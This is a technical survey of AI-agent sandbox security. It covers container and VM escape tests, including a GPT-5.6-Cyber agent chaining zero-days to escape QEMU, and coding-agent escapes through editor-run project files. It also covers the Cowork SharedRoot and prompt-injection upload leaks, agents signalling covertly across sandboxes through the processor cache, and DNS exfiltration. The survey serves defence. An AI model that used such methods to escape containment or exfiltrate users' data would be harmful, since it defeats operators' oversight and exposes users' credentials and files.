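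The evidence on carefully configured containers is thinner and comes mostly from vendors. *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) is a sponsored Help Net Security article by Arnaud Fanthomme, a research scientist at the security company Escape. In Escape's tests, agents got out of misconfigured containers but never out of hardened ones, both with gVisor and with runc, the standard program for starting containers.

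This fits the first SandboxEscapeBench results, in which bad settings accounted for nearly all escapes by the best models. It is weaker evidence about the kernel. A tightly configured runc container is still secure only if the kernel has no exploitable flaw, and an agent with more time or skill may find one that the agents in Escape missed.

Edera, which sells container isolation, ran the 18 scenarios against its own product. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* gives an escape rate of zero "for a properly configured deployment". The product blocked 16 attacks outright. Edera describes one of the other two as a type of kernel attack that it had mitigated, and the last as a host folder that the operator had wrongly shared with the container. The escape rate is therefore zero only if the operator's mistake is left out. Stronger isolation can't correct that mistake, because the operator has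 given the container access to the folder.

Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. SandboxEscapeBench is public and could be used for such tests. Independent comparisons would be more informative than a vendor's test of only its own product, which shows little about how the alternatives would have done.

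### Settings, updates and a hypervisor as the minimum

Correct settings are the easiest defence, and they would have removed all eight weaknesses that the first round's best models exploited almost every time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, lists typical settings. The agent's code runs without administrator rights or any of the kernel's special privileges. It can't change the container's system files, and it has no token for controlling Kubernetes. Each session gets a new sandbox, so that one user's session can't contaminate the next.

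Removing the special privileges would eliminate the weakness in at least four of the eight settings tasks, and withholding the token would eliminate it in a fifth. In the other three, the remedy is for the operator to stop sharing a folder on the host, the host's Docker management interface or its running processes.

These restrictions provide much of a container's protection. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lin and colleagues, in which the kernel's controls on privileges and system calls blocked 68% of attacks that tried to gain higher privileges. Giving the container its own view of the system and limiting its resources blocked only 22%. An operator who turns off the privilege and system-call controls to get a program working is still running a container, but it has lost most of its resistance to attack.

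Updates fix the flaws used in the other ten tasks, and the new models have made it more dangerous to delay them. One task uses a 2024 flaw in runc, which Rashidi also cites as an example of a weakness that agent sandboxes inherit from the software beneath them. Opus 4.5 never exploited it, but Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview succeeded in all five attempts. An operator who had postponed that update would have been safe from the strongest model tested in the first round but exposed to several models soon afterwards.

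Customers who rent a sandbox may not control when it gets updates. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products for running AI-written code. They found clear differences between microVMs, substitute kernels and containers, but not between products of the same kind. The most important variable for customers was how each supplier pins the version of the isolation software it uses. A supplier that stays on an old version leaves its customers exposed even after the software's developers have released a patch.

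Even with good settings and timely updates, a container depends on a kernel that may have unreported flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advises against relying on an ordinary container alone as a strong boundary. As Marchand and colleagues summarize its guidance, the NCSC treats hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum and also recommends a container inside the virtual machine, to remove network access and privileges that the code doesn't need.

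SandboxEscapeBench has the same basic arrangement, and the two login accidents show why the NCSC wants the inner layer to restrict the network. Without a network route from the container to the virtual machine, the agent could not have used the default credentials.

Outgoing traffic needs its own control too. Red Hat ran the same coding agent in a microVM, in an ordinary container with a strict outgoing-traffic filter, and with both protections (*why your ai agent needs two sandboxes benchmark data*, 2026). Red Hat sells the platform it tested, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the product. The filter can stop stolen data from leaving over the network, which the microVM allows, but only the microVM contains an attack on the kernel.

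The NCSC's word "minimum" is also worth taking literally, because Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an agent broke out of a virtual machine using three previously unknown flaws.

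## Virtual machine escape tested: GPT-5.6-Cyber against QEMU

In August 2026, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits told an AI agent to break out of the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in computer security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the model and two access tiers for approved defenders that month. Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first attack crashed the host instead of taking control of it, so only two were complete.

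### A developer's everyday virtual machine

The virtual machine ran under QEMU and KVM on the engineer's development computer. The computer used Debian 12, an older release of a Linux distribution whose maintainers choose which version of each program users get. The engineer had also turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws.

The agent's goal was to read a flag file on the host. It could do anything inside the virtual machine, and it downloaded source code and research papers. The engineer ran the agent on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine remotely, because a failed attack might crash the virtual machine and any agent inside it. The agent could therefore have cheated by opening the file directly, but the engineer could check the finished attack for that.

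The agent needed little help from the engineer, whose main job was to restart the computer by hand when an attack froze it. The prompt contained the goal and a request for a log of findings. The agent could pursue the goal for about 12 hours, starting many subagents and dropping approaches that failed. After each success, the engineer updated the host's software and let the agent try again.

### Three rounds against newer software

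About an hour into the test, the host froze. The agent had found that the host's kernel still had a KVM flaw made public a few weeks earlier. According to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), the flaw let a virtual machine gain full control of its host on both AMD and Intel processors. Nobody had published a working attack, so the agent wrote one. SandboxEscapeBench would have scored the crash as a failure, but the engineer had no doubt that the attack would have worked after more revision.

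The engineer then installed the latest kernel that Debian 12 offered. This time the agent attacked libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to the network. The engineer hadn't known what libslirp was. Debian 12 shipped an old version with a published flaw. It also lacked the fix for a second bug, which the library's developers had fixed without labelling it as a security problem. The agent combined the two flaws to read and change the host's memory, which was enough to escape.

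For the last round, the engineer rebuilt QEMU and libslirp from their developers' latest source code and left out every QEMU feature the virtual machine didn't need. The agent tried several approaches that failed, then searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries for new flaws. Its final attack combined four flaws, three of which were zero-days, meaning the developers didn't yet know about them. The kernel's developers had already fixed the fourth, but Debian hadn't adopted the fix because nobody had recognised the bug as a security issue.

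### What a virtual machine can reach on its host

Software on the host supplies the disk, network connection and screen of a virtual machine, or guest, by responding to the guest's requests. An attacker who controls the guest can send requests that no normal operating system would make. If the host software mishandles one, the attacker may be able to take over that software by corrupting its memory.

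The agent found flaws in most of the host code it could reach.

| Part of the host | What it does for the guest | What the agent found | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVM, in the host's kernel | Runs the guest's code and keeps its memory separate | Three flaws, all of which it used | Fast kernel updates |
| QEMU's simulated devices | Stand in for disks, screens and other hardware | Three flaws, one of which it used | Removing devices the guest doesn't need |
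| libslirp | Connects the guest to the network | Four flaws, three of which it used | A safer way to connect, or no network |
| Other services on the host | Nothing, but the guest could reach them over the network | A printing service with a known flaw | Blocking the guest's access to the host's services |
| The processor | Runs both the guest and the host | A way to read host memory, too unreliable to use | Keeping the kernel's protections on |

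libslirp had a poor reputation long before the test. In 2021, the Red Hat developer Lureau (2021) proposed that QEMU's documentation describe this way of connecting as unsafe, because the library had several known security flaws. Removing features also helped in the test. One of the unused QEMU flaws was in the code that draws the screen, and the agent couldn't exploit it because this virtual machine had no display.

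The damage from an escape also depends on QEMU's permissions. QEMU's *Security* explains that an attacker who takes over a simulated device can do whatever the QEMU process can do on the host. Ideally, QEMU would have access only to things the guest could already use, so the attacker would gain nothing, but in practice it has to make system calls to the host's kernel. *Security* therefore says that QEMU must run without administrator rights, and it describes access policies and system-call filters that confine it further. Management tools have to set up most of these protections, so an operator can't assume they are on.

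For example, a forum user, simal, pointed out in *QEMU escape mitigations* that Proxmox, a product for managing virtual machines, appeared to run QEMU with full administrator rights. A staff member replied that changing this would matter mostly to hosting companies that let untrusted users onto their systems. After the Trail of Bits test, someone reopened the discussion because they needed to run similar models in virtual machines, and found that Proxmox still didn't follow QEMU's main advice. An agent that reads strangers' text should count as an untrusted user, even if it belongs to the company that owns the server.

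The agent could make the printing service use administrator rights to overwrite files, but an access policy blocked the service from accessing the files the agent needed. A similar policy around QEMU might limit an escape. That policy would be less dependable against a flaw in KVM, because KVM is part of the kernel that enforces it.

### How far the headline holds

Trail of Bits titled its article *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), introducing an excerpt with "It won't work". The text of the Trail of Bits article makes a narrower claim, that an "off-the-shelf VM" is not enough. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) treats the result as a sign that virtual machines and operating systems need better maintenance.

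The first two rounds support InfoQ's reading, because the agent relied on flaws that developers had already fixed and an up-to-date host would have had none of them. The last round is harder to explain that way, because no update could have removed the three zero-days. However, the host still had Debian's older kernel, and the fourth flaw let the agent change QEMU's memory. On a fully current kernel, the agent would have needed another way to do that. It might well have found one, since six of the eight flaws it found in that round had no fix at the time, but the test didn't show that it could.

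The agent noticed that the processor protections were off and tried to take advantage, but its successful attacks didn't use any processor flaw.

Starting the agent on the host probably helped it more. From there it could check exactly which software it had to attack, which an agent confined to the guest would have had to infer. It could also continue after crashing the virtual machine, and a person was there to restart the host. Claude Cowork's local sessions are set up similarly, though the app's permission checks limit what the agent loop can do.

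This was also one engineer's test on one computer, so it gives no success rate. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) offers some support. It reports that OpenAI's agents found virtual machine escapes when the company had them attack its own research systems. In another experiment, OpenAI told agents in separate microVMs to exchange secrets without a network connection or shared writable files. They did so by signalling through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. This passed information between two sandboxes but wasn't an escape to the host.

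All these agents had instructions to attack. An attacker who hijacks an office assistant through an email would have to make it attack too, and hours of failed attempts and frozen machines should attract attention. Trail of Bits therefore recommends logging, active monitoring, limits on how long an agent can run, and a fresh environment for each use.

Time limits are less useful against an attack prepared in advance. The agent in the test was trying to build a reliable, reusable attack. An attacker could spend 12 hours developing one on their own computer, then deliver it to a hijacked agent such as the office assistant, which wouldn't need a specialised model or much time to run it.

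### The time between a fix and its arrival

Developers first fix a flaw in their own source code, known as upstream. A distribution such as Debian then has to copy the fix into the older version it ships, and the operator has to install it. The agent took advantage of delays at both later stages, since Debian 12 hadn't adopted several upstream fixes and the engineer hadn't installed a kernel update.

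A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, leaving less time to install updates. The first round of the Trail of Bits test fits this argument, because the agent took about an hour to turn a public flaw into an attack that crashed the host.

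The way QEMU's developers label flaws adds to the delay. QEMU's guide says that they usually treat low-severity flaws as ordinary bugs, leave them out of the public catalogue, and fix them "when time allows". This is reasonable for a project with limited staff that judges each flaw separately, but the agent escaped by combining flaws, including two whose fixes nobody had marked as security fixes. A distribution that looks only for security labels will miss such fixes, so Trail of Bits now considers a rapidly updated distribution a requirement.

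KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* describes a flaw that let some virtual machines on AMD servers reach the host's memory. Fixed kernels existed, but as of November 21, Debian's stable releases still didn't have them. Only hosts that let virtual machines run other virtual machines inside them were at risk, so operators could protect themselves by turning that feature off while they waited for an update.

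AI is making it faster to find and repair flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that an automated system found, validated and generated patches for 948 Linux flaws in one run for $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. These flaws let a program already on a computer gain higher privileges, so fixing them would help most with containers, or after an attacker has escaped into a QEMU process with limited rights. KVM's maintainers have also begun using an automated reviewer to check proposed changes, according to a May mailing-list exchange involving the developer Paolo Bonzini (2026).

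People still have to review the results, and QEMU's volunteers are struggling to keep up. Bennée (2026) writes in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that reports began rising sharply around March. One person filed 120 seemingly valid reports within minutes. QEMU has 5 to 11.5 million lines of code, depending on how one counts, and about two-thirds of the code has active maintainers. Nearly half of the open confidential reports concern neglected parts of the code and will probably go unread.

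That backlog is less worrying for agent sandboxes because the paid maintainers concentrate on the code that runs untrusted virtual machines. Bennée expects the current wave to eventually make QEMU more reliable, as earlier bug-finding tools did. Until then, installing every update immediately won't protect an operator against flaws that attackers find first.

### Firecracker in August and November

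Having less code is another way to reduce the number of flaws. Trail of Bits also ran its agent against Firecracker microVMs. The agent froze the host through kernel flaws that already had upstream fixes, but it didn't escape. The engineer thought it might have succeeded with more time. The article doesn't give the length of this attempt, so it is hard to judge how much stronger Firecracker was.

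The attack on QEMU suggests why a smaller system should help. It needed flaws in QEMU and libslirp as well as KVM, and Firecracker uses neither QEMU nor libslirp. An agent exploiting the same KVM flaws against Firecracker would have had to find new ways to complete the other steps, in much less code.

The code that remains can still have flaws. Vulners' *CVE-2026-5747* describes one in the part of Firecracker that connects simulated devices to the guest. An attacker with administrator rights inside the guest could crash Firecracker and might be able to run code on the host. Updating rapidly can introduce new flaws as well as remove old ones. The Firecracker flaw first appeared in version 1.13.0, so older versions weren't exposed.

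Firecracker also depends on the host's kernel for more than KVM. Vercel, a cloud company that runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, offered $1 million in a public challenge to break its sandbox. In October, a participating researcher disclosed a flaw called PwnEscape. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw exposed the host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes, but that the researcher had run code on the host only in laboratory tests. By November, iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* had reported a full escape.

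*PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) explains that the flaw was in the host kernel's network code, not in KVM. Simulating fewer devices doesn't remove that code, because the host still has to process the network traffic a guest sends. An operator could avoid this kind of flaw by giving the guest no network connection, but many agents need one.

When Vercel announced the challenge, it had warned that a microVM was only half of the protection and that the host's network controls had to work too. An agent can reach something valuable without escaping its virtual machine if the operator has left it a network route there.

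## Harm done while the sandbox held: shared files and approved destinations

The agent that broke out of QEMU had to combine several software flaws. An agent can sometimes do similar damage without breaking its sandbox, because every useful sandbox has to let the agent save its work somewhere and usually has to let it contact a few servers. In 2026, researchers repeatedly got data out of sandboxes, or ran their own code on the host, through files and servers that the agent was allowed to use.

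### Project files that outside programs run

Sandboxes for coding agents usually let the agent write inside the project folder and block changes elsewhere. But the code editor and its extensions read the same folder, and they run outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions. Some project files specify commands for these programs to run. By writing one of those files, an agent can make the editor run a command that the sandbox would have blocked.

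In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report seven weaknesses, most of them of this kind. They did the research at Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring agents on developers' computers. The weaknesses affected four products from three companies: Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; OpenAI's Codex; and Google's coding tools Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

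In one of the Cursor findings, the agent only had to change one file, the project's Python interpreter. This is the program that runs Python code, and Python projects often contain their own copy. The sandbox allowed the change because the file was inside the project. Cursor's Python extension searches a project for interpreters and runs them as part of the search, so it ran the altered version outside the sandbox.

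| Product | What the agent could do from inside | What acted on it outside | Outcome by July 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Alter a project's Python interpreter | The Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Keep Git's records under an unusual name | The Git extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Write a hook, a command that runs when a certain event occurs | Cursor's hook system | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
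| Antigravity | Write a task file for the editor | The editor, which later ran the task | Google accepted the report but downgraded it |
| Codex | Run an approved Git command with harmful options | Git, without asking the user | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Send requests to Docker's background service | Docker, with its own wider privileges | Fixed |
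| Antigravity | Use macOS features that the sandbox policy didn't block | macOS | Google accepted the report but downgraded it |

According to Pillar, in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later act on. That describes the interpreter, Git-records, hook and task findings well, while the others have somewhat different causes. Codex let certain commands skip approval because their names suggested they only displayed information, but Git commands can also write files or start other programs, depending on their options. Docker's background service has broad control of the computer, and the agents could ask it to do things they couldn't do themselves. SandboxEscapeBench included control of Docker among its easiest weaknesses to exploit.

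Antigravity's macOS policy allowed everything except a list of dangerous operations, so it also allowed any dangerous operation missing from the list. Cursor's sandbox had a similar problem. It protected Git's records only at their usual location, but Git can store them elsewhere. The hook flaw involved settings in the format used by Claude Code, a rival product. A company that makes its editor compatible with another company's settings has to protect those settings files too.

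Asking the developer whether to trust a project doesn't solve this, because the agent writes the file after the developer has agreed. A well-timed question could have stopped attacks that used the earlier Claude Code flaws, because in those cases a stranger's settings were already in the project when the developer opened it.

### Google's reason for downgrading its flaws

Google considered both Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the developer or rely on the developer trusting a project that contained planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned project is exactly the everyday risk that coding agents introduce. Cohen and colleagues list fixes for the other five findings but none for these two.

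Google's reasoning makes sense for deciding which bugs to fix first, since most prompt injections fail. But it is little help in judging how well the sandbox works, because a sandbox is meant to limit the harm when an injection succeeds. An operator choosing between products should therefore ask what a hijacked agent can do, and consider separately how hard the agent is to hijack.

### Stopping programs from running what the agent wrote

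Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can start programs. This is easy to add, but most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. People might examine a rare, specific request more carefully than one of many routine ones. Even so, a developer will often have no reason to object when an agent asks to change a Python environment, because that is a normal part of the work.

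Their suggestion to run the editor's helper programs under the same limits as the agent is stronger, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack. The altered interpreter would still run, but it could do no more than the agent could. They also want editors to record whether the user, the original project or the agent created each file, so that an editor could refuse to run an interpreter the agent had changed and still run the user's own. Pillar sells a product that keeps such records, but it mainly shows security staff what happened, and the records alone don't stop an altered interpreter from running.

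Until editors change, operators can put the agent, the editor's extensions and the project in one virtual machine, so that the programs acting on the agent's files also run inside it. That protection ends when someone opens the project on the host, so the files need review before they leave the virtual machine. Ordinary code review may miss the important ones, because Git keeps its own local settings out of a project's version history and developers usually leave out interpreter copies too. Operators can avoid this problem by moving only the reviewed source code to the host and rebuilding everything else there.

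The program that later acts on a file can also be an agent. Anthropic warns that agents keep more and more material between sessions, including memories, standing instructions and the saved state of scheduled tasks. An injection that gets into any of these comes back each time the agent starts. Deleting the sandbox after every task doesn't remove the injection if the memory is kept. Anthropic expects developers will increasingly have to scan this material at the start of a session.

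A main agent can send a subagent to read untrusted pages and return only the facts it needs, which keeps most of the raw text away from the main agent. But if the main agent trusts the subagent's report more than it would have trusted the pages, it is more likely to follow any instruction from those pages that ends up in the report.

### Claude Cowork's access to the whole Mac

On July 23, 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI published a finding they named SharedRoot, about local Claude Cowork sessions on Macs, where Cowork runs the agent's code in a Linux virtual machine. The researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac, outside that folder, without a permission request. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the files within reach included SSH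 keys and cloud credentials, and Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

The agent used a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Cowork had mounted far too much of the Mac's file system there as a writable share, and only permissions inside the virtual machine had kept the agent from opening it. The agent could then reach files that Cowork was supposed to keep from it, which is what matters to the user. News reports described this as an escape from the virtual machine, but the agent didn't break the hypervisor or take over a program on the Mac, as the agent in the Trail of Bits test had to do with QEMU.

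SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) identifies the broad mount as the most consequential part of the design. The kernel flaw gave the agent control of a temporary Linux system with little of value in it. Through the mount, that control gave the agent access to everything the logged-in Mac user could open.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's May report, which said a compromised Cowork agent could damage at most the mounted folder. In the version Accomplish AI tested, that can have been true only for an agent running as an ordinary user inside the virtual machine. For an agent with administrator rights, the limit was the user's whole account.

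Fadilpašić reports that Linux developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June. It was therefore not a zero-day when Accomplish AI published, although Fadilpašić calls it one. As with the QEMU test, the fix took time to arrive. On July 21, Ubuntu, a widely used Linux distribution, still listed several of its kernel versions as vulnerable or awaiting a fix.

### Anthropic's response to SharedRoot

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix. It treated the researchers' suggestions as additional layers of defence. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, and the researchers said the attack did not appear to work there.

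Anthropic had dismissed the earlier Windows finding because the attacker already had to be running code on the host. That argument doesn't apply to SharedRoot, because the attack starts with code inside the virtual machine, where Cowork runs whatever code the agent writes. A virtual machine that contains an agent reading strangers' documents has to withstand hostile code, so "informative" seems too mild a label.

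The practical risk is smaller than the estimate of 500,000 users suggests. SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks, and the researchers did not establish whether the same method worked on Windows. Fewer people have run local sessions since the October move to the cloud, although *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* (Legouge, 2026) reports that subscribers could continue tasks they had already started on their own computers. Organisations that still run Cowork locally should check which kernel the virtual machine uses, because the Claude app's version number isn't enough to tell whether the kernel has the fix.

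Updating the kernel removes one flaw, but agents have shown that they can find new ones. Sharing less of the Mac would also protect against those. Accomplish AI recommended mounting only the folders the user had connected, or at least making the broad mount read-only. The first option is much better, because a read-only mount would stop the agent from changing files, but the agent could still read the user's keys and try to send them out.

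Even a narrow mount can give an agent access to files outside the mounted folder, because the folder may contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location on the disk. Anthropic warns that software has to follow the link before it checks whether the agent may use the location. If it checks first, a link in an approved folder can lead to a forbidden one. Company administrators can also restrict which folders their staff may connect to Cowork.

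### The leak through Anthropic's own servers

Even a sandbox with a narrow mount contains the user's documents, and a hijacked agent may try to send them out of it. Cowork defended against this with a network allowlist. The list had to include the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models and related services, because Cowork doesn't work without it.

That interface also accepts file uploads. In January 2026, soon after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use this to steal files. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called the method "a creative workaround". The attack began with a document in the user's connected folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the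 attacker's key.

Cowork's proxy let the upload through because it was going to an approved address. The proxy did not check whose account would receive the files. No part of the sandbox malfunctioned, but the files went to the attacker's account, where the attacker could download them.

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) describes the vulnerability as an existing, unfixed Claude bug that carried over to Cowork. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it would update the virtual machine.

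The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token and rejects those with any other key, including one an attacker has put in a document. Claude can still contact Anthropic, but only as the session's user. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

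Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't make the same check. The servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request, and the attacker's key was valid. Only software on the user's side could detect that the key didn't belong to that session.

An agent with administrator rights inside Cowork's virtual machine might be able to disable or avoid a proxy that runs there, and SharedRoot later gave an agent those rights. The outer allowlist would still permit traffic to Anthropic's address. Cloud sessions are better protected because their traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox.

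Anthropic groups the leak with the phishing exercise and says the model's own defences couldn't have helped in either case, because there was nothing unusual to detect. That is convincing for the phishing exercise, in which the user pasted in the instructions, but less so for the leak. The leak began with instructions hidden in a document to use an unfamiliar key. This is a standard prompt injection of the kind that Anthropic trains its models to resist, so the model might have caught it. The case for a check on the account is just as strong either way, because the check works even when the model follows injected instructions.

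### An approved server that passed data on

On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, which lets customers restrict a sandbox to a list of approved domains. AIR found that code inside a restricted sandbox could still send data to a server that wasn't on the list, and checking the account would not have prevented this.

Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, outlines the method. Computers use digital certificates to prove their identity when they set up an encrypted connection. AIR's researchers designed a certificate that, when sent to an approved server, caused that server to send a request containing the stolen information to a server the attacker controlled. The sandbox had contacted only the approved server, so its filter detected nothing wrong.

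The only account of Vercel's response comes from AIR, whose co-founder, Niv Hoffman, said that Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately reply to Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack but couldn't rule it out, and said it seemed to have existed for a long time. Vercel's $1 million challenge to break the sandbox had been due to close on September 1, six weeks before AIR published.

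Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation, last updated in September, helps explain why the flaw is hard to fix. For an ordinary approved domain, the firewall reads the destination's name from the unencrypted start of the connection, then forwards the rest without decrypting it. Claude Code's proxy normally works the same way. Such a filter can check the destination name that the sandboxed code gives, but it can't inspect the request itself or what the server does next.

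Another consequence, according to the same page, arises because large hosting companies run many sites behind shared servers. A program can give an approved site's name when it opens a connection, then request a different site on the same servers once the traffic is encrypted. Many hosting companies reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't by default. The page therefore recommends approving narrow, single-purpose addresses whose servers host nothing else.

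Vercel's firewall can also decrypt traffic to chosen domains. The sandbox's connection then ends at the firewall, which opens its own connection to the destination. In principle, this should keep a certificate made inside the sandbox from reaching the approved server. It would also let the firewall make sure that a request goes to the site it names. But programs in the sandbox have to accept the firewall's own certificate, which some will do only after extra configuration, and the firewall can read everything they send to those domains. Decryption also doesn't work for every kind of traffic; for example, Vercel can't alter requests to a Postgres database.

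AIR's flaw matters only to customers who have set up a list of domains. By default, a Vercel sandbox can contact the whole public internet, so an agent there needs no special certificate to send data out. This lets customers install software without setting up a policy first, but anyone who runs an agent on private data has to change the default.

### Permission to contact a server covers everything it can do

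Since the Cowork leak, Anthropic has described each entry on its allowlist as a grant of capability rather than a place Claude may contact, because an agent that can reach a domain can use every function available there. For example, approving Anthropic's API also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

An approved server can also forward stolen data through behavior its operator did not intend, as the Vercel server did through its handling of certificates. An agent may also attack an approved server and use it for its own purposes, as OpenAI's agent did with a package service in July 2026. GitLab (2026) concludes that an agent that takes over a destination on the allowlist can reach whatever that destination can reach.

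A short list of approved destinations therefore does not guarantee a small risk. Approving one large file-hosting service may let an agent do more than approving twenty servers that each answer a single kind of question. The operator needs to check what each server does, who else can receive data through it and what other systems it can contact.

| Check | What the operator controls | What it would stop | What it can miss |
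|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Whose key or login a request carries | Uploads to an attacker's account, as in the Cowork leak | Data that the agent posts publicly from the owner's own account |
| Method and function | Whether a request reads or writes, and which part of the service it uses | Uploads to a service that the agent only needs to query | Data hidden in the address of a read request |
| Volume | How much data a session can send | Copying of whole folders | A password or key, which may be only a few dozen characters |
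| Name lookups | Which domain names the sandbox can look up | Data hidden in the names themselves | Data sent over permitted connections |
| Files | Which of the agent's files outside programs may load or run | The altered interpreter, hook and task files | Harmful code that looks like ordinary work |

The proxy usually has to decrypt traffic to check the account and method, because a filter that sees only the destination's name can't apply those checks. The checks also have to refuse any request they don't recognise. In Vercel's system, a rule can match certain requests to an approved domain, such as those that send data to one function, and add the owner's key to them. But requests that match no rule still go through unchanged, so an agent could use a different function of the same service or supply an attacker's key, much as in the Cowork leak. To prevent this, the operator has to add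 a final rule that rejects everything else.

When a proxy outside the sandbox adds the keys, the software that handles them becomes a target. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let a malicious add-on send a developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker after the developer had approved the add-on. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. Keys that expire quickly and permit only a few actions reduce the damage from such a flaw.

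A limit on how much data an agent can send is the weakest network check for protecting secrets. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the attacker wanted a single credentials file, which would fit within any practical limit. Limits are more useful for slowing the theft of large document collections and alerting someone that an agent is sending far more than its task requires.

Operators can easily overlook name lookups because they happen before a connection. Before connecting to a website, a computer asks a DNS server to translate the site's name into a numerical address. That request can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns the domain can receive data placed in the name even if the sandbox never connects to the site. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that the security company BeyondTrust found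 this weakness in an Amazon service for running agents' code. The service's sandbox mode blocked general internet access but still performed lookups, which the researchers used to send data out and to control code inside the sandbox. Amazon's documentation now describes the mode as performing lookups and having limited network access.

Vercel's strictest setting blocks DNS lookups along with all other outgoing traffic, and a list of approved domains restricts them. But if a customer approves only IP address ranges, the sandbox can look up any name, even when those ranges cover only a private network. An operator who believes the sandbox can reach only internal machines could still lose data through these lookups. The most reliable way to find such a gap is to run a harmless program in the sandbox that tries to contact, or just look up, a server that should be out of reach.

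None of the network checks can determine whether a permitted message should be sent. The support agent that posted login tokens in a public comment used its owner's account and a function it needed for its job, and the tokens were short. A proxy could search outgoing comments for text that looks like a token, but it would probably miss a confidential paragraph in ordinary prose. An operator can prevent that kind of leak more reliably by giving the agent that reads public tickets no access to the tokens, or no ability to post publicly.

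## Placing an agent that reads outside mail in a demilitarised zone

Companies have long kept the servers that accept mail from strangers in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate part of the network, so that an attacker who takes over the mail server doesn't also get into the internal network. An agent that reads the same mail is exposed to the same senders, and putting the agent in a DMZ too can limit what they gain by hijacking it.

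### How a DMZ protects the network behind a mail server

A mail server has to accept connections from anyone, which makes it a frequent target. *Guidelines on Electronic Mail Security*, a 2007 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns against the two simplest places to put one, on the internal network and in front of the company's firewall. An attacker who compromises a mail server on the internal network has a short route to every machine around it. A server in front of the firewall gets little or no protection from the network and has to rely on its own security.

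The DMZ is a compromise in which an outer firewall admits mail from the internet and an inner firewall limits what the mail server can reach inside. NIST's 2002 firewall guide described a DMZ as the network that connects two firewalls, and explained that the inner firewall can restrict connections from compromised servers. Its replacement, *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), points out that DMZs have no single technical definition. One firewall with a separate connection for the DMZ can also be used instead of two. In either layout, traffic between the DMZ and the internal network passes through a firewall, which should block everything the company hasn't expressly permitted.

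Guidance varies on whether a machine in the DMZ may open a connection inward. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, allows chosen devices in a DMZ to reach high-value systems through specified connections. DoD's *CMMC Assessment Guide*, which covers the security of US defence contractors, recommends blocking access from the DMZ to internal networks by default. In LMU's *DMZ Design* (2026), a set of teaching notes on industrial networks, the protected machines open connections out to the DMZ, and no connection may run straight through it.

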